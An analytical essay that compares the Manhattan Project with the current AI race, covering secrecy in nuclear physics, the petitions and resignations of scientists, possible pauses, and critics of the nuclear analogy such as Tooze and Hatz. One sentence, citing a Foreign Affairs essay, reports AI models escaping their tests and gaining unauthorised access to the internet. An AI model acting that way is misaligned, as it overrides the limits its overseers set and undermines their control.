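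By the end of 1944 the danger of a German bomb had clearly passed, but the project kept up its pace even after Hitler's defeat, according to *Physics Today*'s *The Early Days of Pugwash*. Japan was not a rival in the race, since it was commonly known to lack the resources to make a bomb. Yet CERN Courier reports that few people at Los Alamos asked whether they should continue.

Some of those in charge had other purposes by then. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who worked at Los Alamos with the British, heard General Groves say at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat admits that he may not have remembered the exact words, though he was sure of the meaning. In 1945 officials also hoped that the bomb would spare them an invasion of Japan.

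### Was it a mistake to race?

One conclusion is that belief in a race can be both false and harmful. The Allies kept rushing to build the bomb before Germany after Germany had stopped trying to build one, and the main result was that nuclear weapons arrived years earlier than they otherwise would have. Einstein came close to saying this in 1947, when he told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing had he known Germany would fail.

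He may have been too hard on himself. Katja Grace wrote a case study of Szilard for MIRI, an institute that works on the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015), she concludes that the committee Roosevelt set up after Einstein's letter does not seem to have caused the later acceleration.

In the late 1950s the United States again raced to catch a rival that was not ahead. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960, and the United States hurried to close this "missile gap". In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, compared with about forty American ones.

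The usual reply is that the bomb's builders could not have known, and that a Nazi monopoly would have been worse than an early bomb. Ord accepts this. He thinks racing probably made a German bomb a little more likely, because signs of American work slightly spurred the Germans on, but he still considers it a reasonable way to keep Hitler from having the only bomb.

The reply is a much better defence of starting than of continuing. Suppose a physicist in 1940 thought Germany had a 20% chance of being the only country with the bomb if the Allies did nothing, and a 5% chance if they raced. Racing would then cut the risk of the worst outcome by 15 percentage points. If both figures had fallen to 1% by late 1944, racing would no longer reduce that risk, but the danger of an arms race with the Soviet Union would remain. The Allies could also have avoided some of their ignorance by spying more,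 and the Americans could have listened to the British.

American officials expected the Soviet bomb to take about a decade, but it took four years. Governments have therefore underestimated their rivals as well as overestimated them, and two false alarms do not show that most races are imaginary. The safest lesson is that governments should spend heavily on finding out how close their rivals are, and keep checking after the work has begun.

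### Is there a race with China?

Americans know far more about how close China is than the Allies knew about Germany, because anyone can download the leading Chinese models and test them. The tests described earlier put Z.ai's recent models roughly four to seven months behind the best American ones. A rival that close could plausibly come first, perhaps through one good idea. But the tests cover only released models, and either country may have stronger ones in private.

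There is less evidence about what each side is trying to do. Several American companies say they are working towards AGI, and the commission that advises Congress on China asked for a state programme to race for it. The programme the government did set up, the Genesis Mission, has a different aim. Many Chinese developers give their models' weights away, which makes more sense for firms looking for users than for firms pursuing a decisive advantage. That doesn't rule out a secret state project alongside them.

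The American evidence may look more alarming from Beijing. Four companies are spending over $700 billion this year, and officials keep comparing their plans to the Manhattan Project. A Chinese adviser could use this to argue that China has to hurry, and an American could then cite China's hurry as proof that the race was real all along.

A government that wanted better evidence could watch for several signs:

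- leading researchers who stop publishing, as American physicists did in 1940
- very large data centres that serve no customers
- state orders that put one project first in line for chips and power
- a sudden end to the release of weights by companies that used to publish them

Each of these signs has an innocent explanation. A company might stop publishing weights, for example, because it wants to charge for its models. But several signs together would be hard to explain without a crash programme. It would also help to decide in advance what evidence would count against a race. Nobody on the Manhattan Project seems to have decided what news from Germany would be a reason to stop.

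Even with a real and close rival, building faster may not be the best protection. Hatz reports that scholars tend to avoid calling AI competition as a whole an "arms race" because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, though countries can race for military uses of it. She also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can backfire by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. If the model is right, the small gap that makes the American fear plausible also makes it riskier to respond by building faster.

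### Keeping fission out of the journals

Szilard tried to hold back the science before any government had a serious bomb programme. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs the attempt from letters and cables. As early as 1935, Szilard wanted nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists found the idea alien, and some suspected he had patented the chain reaction to make money.

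In March 1939 Szilard and Fermi, at Columbia University, confirmed that fission releases neutrons. Their groups sent papers to *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller asked Fermi to withhold the results. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's decision and asked the journal to wait.

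Szilard and his friends then cabled Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris with a plan that would have let physicists hold back from publishing without losing much. They would still send papers to journals, which would record who had been first but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists backed the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

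The French refused, partly because of accidents. Szilard had written to them in February that a cable might follow, but they heard nothing for weeks and assumed he had given up. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. A news agency also wrongly reported that a group in Washington had already announced the crucial result.

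But the French also had better reasons to publish. They expected power stations long before bombs, and they found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact not to publish that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose their research funding. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

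MIRI treats this as largely the end of the secrecy effort, but by Weart's account the most complete censorship came a year later. In 1940 Szilard withheld his own reactor paper and persuaded Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, to delay one that pointed the way to plutonium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to suppress the finding about graphite, and agreed only after George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, asked him too. Roosevelt's uranium committee would not impose rules. In June, as France was falling, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors proposing that his own committee check papers on fission before publication. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject.

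Grace concludes that, judging by the odds at the time, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but they may have made little difference in the end because Germany fell behind for other reasons. Keeping Fermi's graphite paper unpublished looks like his greatest success, but the Germans missed the Soviet measurement in the journal where Fermi's would have appeared, so they might have missed his too.

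Withholding results from Germany was part of the race. Szilard wanted to keep them secret while he pressed Roosevelt to fund more research. He showed that competing scientists can agree to withhold knowledge from an enemy, which is much easier than agreeing to stop building.

The German physicists may have come closer to stopping. FAS says they had a quiet consensus to play down the bomb so that they would not have to make one for Hitler. *War on Heisenberg*, a review in the London Review of Books, also cites evidence that they wanted only a reactor, but adds that Werner Heisenberg, their leading physicist, apparently thought a bomb impracticable. If so, the fact that he didn't build one is weak evidence that he chose to hold back. Ord says that Heisenberg realised only after the war how strongly the 1942 reactor result would have supported a much larger programme.

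### One resignation and seventy signatures

Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, when it was clear that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of Pugwash, the disarmament movement he later founded, reports that he was accused of spying, that his belongings disappeared on the train journey home, and that he was not allowed to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Other scientists at Los Alamos had much the same information about Germany, and his reasons might have persuaded some of them if they had heard them.

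Other scientists did not object in large numbers until the bomb existed. On 17 July 1945, the day after the test in New Mexico, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition to President Truman. They asked him to weigh the danger of starting an arms race, and not to use the bomb unless Japan had first had the chance to surrender with full knowledge of the terms. According to Ord, the petition went through James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state and opposed it, and it never reached Truman. Groves then took action against Szilard and dismissed many of the signatories. The 70 signatories made up about 1% of the project's scientists, though secrecy limited whom Szilard could ask.

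Byrnes had already given Szilard one reason for using the bomb. The project had cost two billion dollars, he said, and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Ord calls this a terrible reason, and at best a case for bombing civilians to win votes. This telling relies only on Szilard's account of the conversation, and officials had weightier motives, including the wish to avoid an invasion. Still, the remark shows how secrecy can make a project harder to stop. Officials had hidden the spending from most of Congress, so they would have to justify all of it at once, which would have been difficult if the bomb had not been used.

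In 1944 Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, hoping that governments could agree to restraints and prevent an arms race. He won over Roosevelt, who sent him to Churchill, but Churchill rejected the idea outright. Soviet spies already had many of the secrets, so the Allies would have risked little by trying.

### AI workers and companies in 2026

The AI workers who signed "Pacing the Frontier", the 2026 letter asking the industry to slow down, were much better placed than Szilard, who addressed his petition to one person who never saw it. Their letter was public and came while the technology was still in development, so politicians and customers could take a side.

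AI researchers can also leave more freely than the Manhattan Project's scientists could. Those who resign may have to keep trade secrets, but they can usually say publicly that the work is dangerous. Money is now the stronger reason to stay, at least at Anthropic, where staff hold valuable shares. In 1940 Szilard suggested paying young physicists extra to make up for the reputation they would lose by not publishing. An AI employee's shares work against such restraint, because they are likely to be worth more if the company keeps its lead.

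A resignation may also achieve less in AI than it would have in the Manhattan Project. The United States had only one bomb project, and it depended on a few people whom Groves could hardly have replaced, so a dozen well-chosen resignations in 1943 might have delayed the bomb considerably. When an AI researcher quits one company, its competitors keep working, and the researcher may join one of them.

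Some companies temporarily paused parts of their work in 2026, which the Manhattan Project never did. A short pause to repair safeguards does a company little harm, but a long one would put it in Joliot-Curie's position, where holding back makes sense only if the others do too. Szilard could at least offer the French a dated manuscript to prove that they had been first. Nobody has found a similar way to compensate a company for the customers it would lose, so a government would probably have to impose a longer pause on all the companies. A government worried about China would then want China to pause too.

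Investors ask AI companies a version of Byrnes's question. Byrnes was concerned with money already spent, which is a bad reason to continue a project. Investors want future returns, so it is rational for them to press the companies to continue, and the pressure grows with every data centre they fund. But the companies could also lose customers if a model does serious harm, which gives them a reason for caution that Groves did not have.

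### Would the bomb have come anyway?

One argument against restraint is that it only changes who gets a technology and when. On this view, without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come a few years later, and several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. If AI is similar, a pause would do little except let others catch up.

The first half is plausible. Soon after the discovery of fission, physicists in at least six countries saw that a bomb might be possible. Much of the Manhattan Project's expense came from haste, and postwar teams found cheaper ways to separate uranium, so a later bomb would have needed less money and less political will.

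The claim that several countries would have built the bomb at about the same time is much weaker, because the countries that followed the United States relied on the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union had its spies and the example of Hiroshima, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Without the project, both countries would have lost this help. Losing the spies alone would probably have delayed the Soviet bomb to 1950 or 1951, and without Hiroshima it might have come later still. The United States had more money and physicists than any other country, but spending 0.4% of GDP on a bomb would have been harder to justify in peacetime. It could still have been first, in the mid-1950s, or it could have come second.

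Building the bomb later would not necessarily have been worse. Stalin died in March 1953, and his successors might have been more willing to accept international control. But two hostile governments might also have acquired the bomb before anyone had seen what it did to a city.

How much a pause would shrink the American lead in AI depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American ones. If they work largely independently, a six-month American pause could wipe out most or all of a lead of four to seven months. If they learn what works from American models and published methods, they would slow down as well, and the gap would shrink by less. The measured lag doesn't show which is the case, because Chinese developers could be the same distance behind either way. A long enough pause would help to show it, but would put the American lead at risk.

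## What the analogy is good for, and what its critics say

Nuclear history can't show how much a pause would shrink the American lead in AI. Most arguments based on the bomb likewise depend on facts about AI that somebody has to find out. Some scholars still think the comparison is worth making, because it can help people think about AI even where the two cases differ.

### What scholars use it for

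For her review, Hatz searched two databases of academic articles, a collection of preprints and the web for English-language works that mentioned AI together with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" or "IAEA". The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) inspects countries' nuclear material to check that they are not making weapons from it. She then added works cited in those she had found.

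Hatz considered only works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She excluded those that didn't engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no explicit recommendations, or only recommended applying existing international law to particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons. She sorted the remaining 43 into four areas.

| Problem area | Part of nuclear history | One lesson that authors draw for AI |
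|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | The 1940s, from fission to the first plans for international control | Secrecy can harm an organisation's decisions and other countries' trust |
| International security | Deterrence and arms races | Countries share complex safety technology only with partners they trust |
| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA and arms-control treaties | Inspectors might be able to check an AI treaty if they concentrate on chips |
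| Domestic safety rules | Nuclear power regulators and liability law | Developers should show in advance that risks stay below a set limit |

Hatz's central finding is that the nuclear case is useful to authors in several ways even if AI doesn't closely resemble it. They borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe rivals when the stakes are very high. They take warnings from nuclear policies that failed, or that would fail for AI because it is different. They also use the history to widen the range of policies people will discuss. After the war, American officials proposed giving an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work is in the review, revive that idea for new technologies, and the precedent makes such an ambitious proposal easier to take seriously.

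### Could any comparison pass?

This defence would justify almost any comparison. If a nuclear policy would work for AI, the scholar has found a template, and if it wouldn't, the scholar has found a warning. Someone could compare AI with beekeeping on the same terms, find that beekeeping methods don't work for AI, and count that as a lesson. Hatz says some common ground helps, but she doesn't say how much is necessary.

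For the analogy to give a useful warning, the two cases must be quite similar, but only on one point. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, another team in the review, the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They infer that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. The fact that AI is software, or that companies make it, doesn't affect this inference. But the inference fails if a country that is behind in AI would rather accept second place than an uncontrolled race.

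Borrowed concepts need the same checking. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth applies two games from Cold War strategy to AI. In each game, each side can race or hold back, and the table ranks the outcomes for one side from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| This side races alone | 4 | 4 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
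| The rival races alone | 1 | 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma and chicken differ only in whether losing the race is worse than both sides racing. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the two sides need an enforceable agreement to avoid a race. In chicken, a side that is sure its rival will race does better to hold back. Kluth thinks chicken fits AI better because a race could end in extinction. But he also quotes Trump saying "Whoever wins AI wins", and someone who believes that is probably playing the prisoner's dilemma.

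Neither game fits AI exactly. In chicken, a driver who swerves is safe, but a country that stopped building dangerous AI could still be harmed by an accident in its rival's laboratories. The larger that danger is, the less a country gains by holding back alone. The Cold War games help show which facts matter, but people still have to establish those facts for AI.

The analogy requires the least similarity between the two cases when it is used to widen the range of policies people consider. Serious people once proposed international control of atomic energy, and governments failed to agree on it. This history doesn't show that international control would be good for AI, and it also makes crash programmes and sabotage easier to propose.

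Hatz's selection also favours the analogy. Two of her rules require a detailed nuclear case and a policy recommendation, and a critic who argued in general terms against comparing AI with the bomb would probably offer neither. Her method is a reasonable way to find out how scholars use the analogy. It gives weaker support to her conclusion that the analogy's scholarly value is clear, because people who choose to use a tool seldom report that it is useless. Still, most of the selected works that consider an IAEA for AI stress the limits of the idea.

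### Many uses and no finished product

AI Frontiers calls it "conceptually flawed" to build AI policy around the nuclear analogy, especially because AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy. A government can keep bomb-grade uranium from nearly everyone with little disruption, but keeping powerful AI chips from everyone would also stop hospitals and engineers from using them. Arms control also requires a way to tell permitted things from forbidden ones. An inspector can recognise a missile, but a model that finds security flaws may help either the people fixing them or the people exploiting them.

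The objection that AI has many uses is weaker against narrow comparisons than against broad ones. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, and governments have tried to control the dangerous materials while allowing power stations. Some works in Hatz's review propose treating advanced chips in a similar way, because they are physical objects from a few suppliers. Others would limit only specific military uses of AI. AI's many uses don't by themselves rule out these proposals, though the proposals have other problems. For example, chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium.

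Martin and Halina object that AI has no agreed end point like the New Mexico test. Researchers struggle to agree even on what counts as general intelligence in animals.

The lack of a clear end point could make AI harder to regulate. A 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika published in Russian, argues that the use of the bomb in 1945 turned fear into political action and that AI has had no comparable event. Models have escaped from their tests and gained unauthorised access to the internet, but these incidents did no large-scale damage and were remote from most people's lives.

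The contrast is slightly overstated, because the first bomb was an end point only for the people who had to build it. The United States tested a fusion bomb seven years later, and governments are still managing the consequences. Martin and Halina partly accept this. They think success in AI has to include managing the technology well, and they doubt that the Manhattan Project succeeded by that standard either.

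### Releasing a model to the public

Gibbons quotes another objection from the *Foreign Affairs* essay, that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a technology that so many people can use and improve. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the essay, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models, whereas inspectors can track the materials for a bomb.

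The closest nuclear precedent for publishing a model's weights is probably President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" plan of 1953, which offered countries nuclear technology if they agreed not to use it for weapons. But an inspector could visit a reactor afterwards and account for its fuel, and the supplier could refuse to send more. A company that publishes weights has neither kind of control over the people who download them.

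A company that keeps the weights and sells access can cut off a customer or withdraw the model. The objection is therefore strong for open-weight models but much weaker for models available only through a company's servers.

### Does the comparison encourage racing?

Some critics worry more about what the analogy leads people to do than about whether it is accurate. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big AI companies, says that talk of an arms race makes any restraint on those companies look unpatriotic, like blocking the Manhattan Project. *Today's AI Threat*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the nuclear arms race. The analogy also makes secrecy look normal, though Zaidi and Dafoe found, in a study included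 in Hatz's review, that secrecy could damage deliberation and trust.

People also use nuclear history to argue for restraint. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, the historian Ferguson (2026) calls for the kind of arms control that stabilised the Cold War. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed an IAEA for AI (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that domestic governance of AI is more urgent than international frameworks, as was the case with nuclear weapons.

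The lessons people draw from the analogy depend on which part of nuclear history they choose. The Manhattan Project was an effort to build a weapon quickly, while later treaties aimed to limit it. Hatz finds that early works on AI often looked at the 1940s and that recent ones more often look at treaties and regulators. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, takes from nuclear inspections the modest lesson that experts should work out now how to check AI agreements, even if politicians seem unlikely to want any.

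It is hard to tell whether the comparison makes officials more inclined to race, because those who already want to race may find "Manhattan Project" a convenient name for it. Researchers could test this by showing officials the same proposal with and without the name and seeing whether their support changed.

### Tooze's objection

Nuclear history can also be too comforting. The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that people give treaties and inspectors too much credit for limiting nuclear weapons to nine states. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, Israeli air strikes destroyed those of Iraq and Syria, and Sweden and Switzerland decided that a bomb would cost too much. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

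Adam Tooze thinks the analogy appeals to people largely because it comforts them. He made the argument in the *Financial Times* on 2 October 2026 and in his newsletter the next day. *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) describes a pattern in which uncertain people look to history and find a story whose ending reassures them. They don't have to mention the ending, because everyone knows that the Allies defeated fascism and that the Cold War ended without a nuclear war. Tooze notes that people talk about the Manhattan Project much more than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He worries that they will underestimate both the danger of AI and how new the situation is.

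Tooze adds that the Manhattan Project is the wrong part of nuclear history for anyone worried about human extinction. In the Arabic version of his column, he dates that danger to the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. He associates it with Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, a satire about the madness of nuclear deterrence.

His main point is that the two were funded differently. The Manhattan Project was state industrial policy, whereas AI, he writes in the Chinese version in Caixin, came out of private search-engine and advertising businesses. Those businesses first paid for it from their large cash reserves, then turned to Wall Street as the race became more expensive. As a result, a dangerous technology now depends on what he calls "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering".

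AI is harder to stop than the Manhattan Project was. Tooze credits a colleague, Esteban Actis, with observing that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Actis himself goes further, arguing that a halt to the AI boom would bring down the American economy and that nobody therefore has an incentive to slow it down.

The claim about comfort is the weaker part of the argument. Anyone who remembers a historical danger belongs to a society that survived it, so the same objection applies to nearly every historical analogy. Tooze applies it to several others. Many people also use the bomb analogy to alarm rather than reassure. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared himself to Szilard, according to the *Foreign Affairs* essay. Szilard spent years trying to prevent the outcome he feared.

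The claim about finance is easier to check, and much of it holds up. If the government had cancelled the Manhattan Project in 1944, its builders and tradesmen would quickly have found other war work, because labour was scarce. No shareholders or lenders would have lost money. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment now takes more than four times the share of American GDP that spending on the bomb took at its peak. The Institute for New Economic Thinking calls data-centre investment the main source of growth in an otherwise sluggish American economy. But halting AI investment would also reduce chip imports, so American output would fall by less than the spending did.

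Debt could make the damage worse. Arab News' *The AI bubble’s shaky math* describes a shift in AI funding from shares towards bonds, leases and private loans, which link back to banks and insurers. Losses on loans can spread much further than losses on shares. The dot-com crash of the early 2000s hurt shareholders badly but did not cause a banking crisis, because most of the losses were in shares.

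Actis is less convincing when he rules out restraint. Governments could limit the largest training runs and still let companies use their data centres to serve customers. Investors would lose some of the growth they had hoped for, but the data centres would keep earning money, so the shock would be much smaller than if construction stopped.

Private funding also distinguishes AI from nuclear weapons less sharply than Tooze's contrast suggests. His column cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of that went to private contractors, who worked hard to keep Washington alarmed. The later arms race is therefore a better guide to commercial pressure than the Manhattan Project.

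The railway boom may be a better guide still. Fortune (2026) describes how the banker Jay Cooke promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific railway in the early 1870s. As a share of the world economy, that would be more than $1 trillion today. His bank failed in 1873 and a financial panic followed, but the line was running to the Pacific coast ten years later. A crash could therefore interrupt AI construction for some years without ending it.

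### What electricity shows and hides

Critics of the nuclear comparison have many alternatives. Hatz notes that Matthijs Maas's 2023 survey of analogies for AI includes fire, contact with aliens, climate change and the human brain. Each analogy highlights some features of AI and obscures others.

Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI to the electrical grid. Private companies started the grid, it grew piecemeal, and people disagreed about who should control it. It needed regulation before it could work on a large scale, and its effects spread across all of society. Someone who thinks of AI like this will ask about prices, safety standards and who gets access, questions that rarely come up when people talk about the Manhattan Project. Martin and Halina think AI would benefit from a duller comparison, because comparing it to the bomb encourages people to imagine either paradise or catastrophe.

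The electricity grid is a poor guide to other dangers, because electricity can't plan an attack and no country expected to gain lasting dominance by building the first power station. In *Foreign Policy*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that nuclear weapons are a better comparison than electrification. His reasons include the need for coordination and the early years of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. But market speculation hardly distinguishes nuclear weapons from electrification, since American investors speculated heavily in electricity companies in the 1920s.

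Officials can use different comparisons for different questions. The grid may be useful for deciding how hospitals should buy AI, and nuclear inspections for deciding how to check a treaty on chips. Mistakes are more likely when someone applies a conclusion about one question to the other.

### A test for claims about the Manhattan Project

Four questions will expose most weak comparisons:

- **Units:** Which people, organisations or years does the claim compare?
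- **Measure:** What does it count or judge, and does it do so in the same way on both sides?
- **Inference:** What does it conclude about AI, and what would have to be true for that to follow?
- **Breaking difference:** Which difference between the two cases would make the conclusion false?

*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, draws the lesson that "scientists possess considerable influence and agency", and therefore bear a profound responsibility. It compares the bomb's scientists with today's AI researchers, but influence varies widely within both groups. Szilard and Oppenheimer had far more than a junior chemist at Oak Ridge, and the head of an AI laboratory has far more than a new recruit.

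It is unclear how to measure scientists' influence, because they can affect whether a project starts, whether it succeeds and how others use the result. Szilard and Oliphant helped to start the bomb programme, and a few specialists made implosion work. The scientists had much less influence over the bomb's use. In the Franck Report of 1945, a group of physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon, but the government did so anyway.

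The analogy implies that AI researchers have similar power, but this is true only if their employers can't easily do without them. Competition between companies could invalidate the inference, and so could AI agents that do more of the research.

The quotation is therefore too broad. The Manhattan Project supports the narrower claim that a few scientists can do a lot to get a dangerous technology built, but much less to control what happens to it afterwards.
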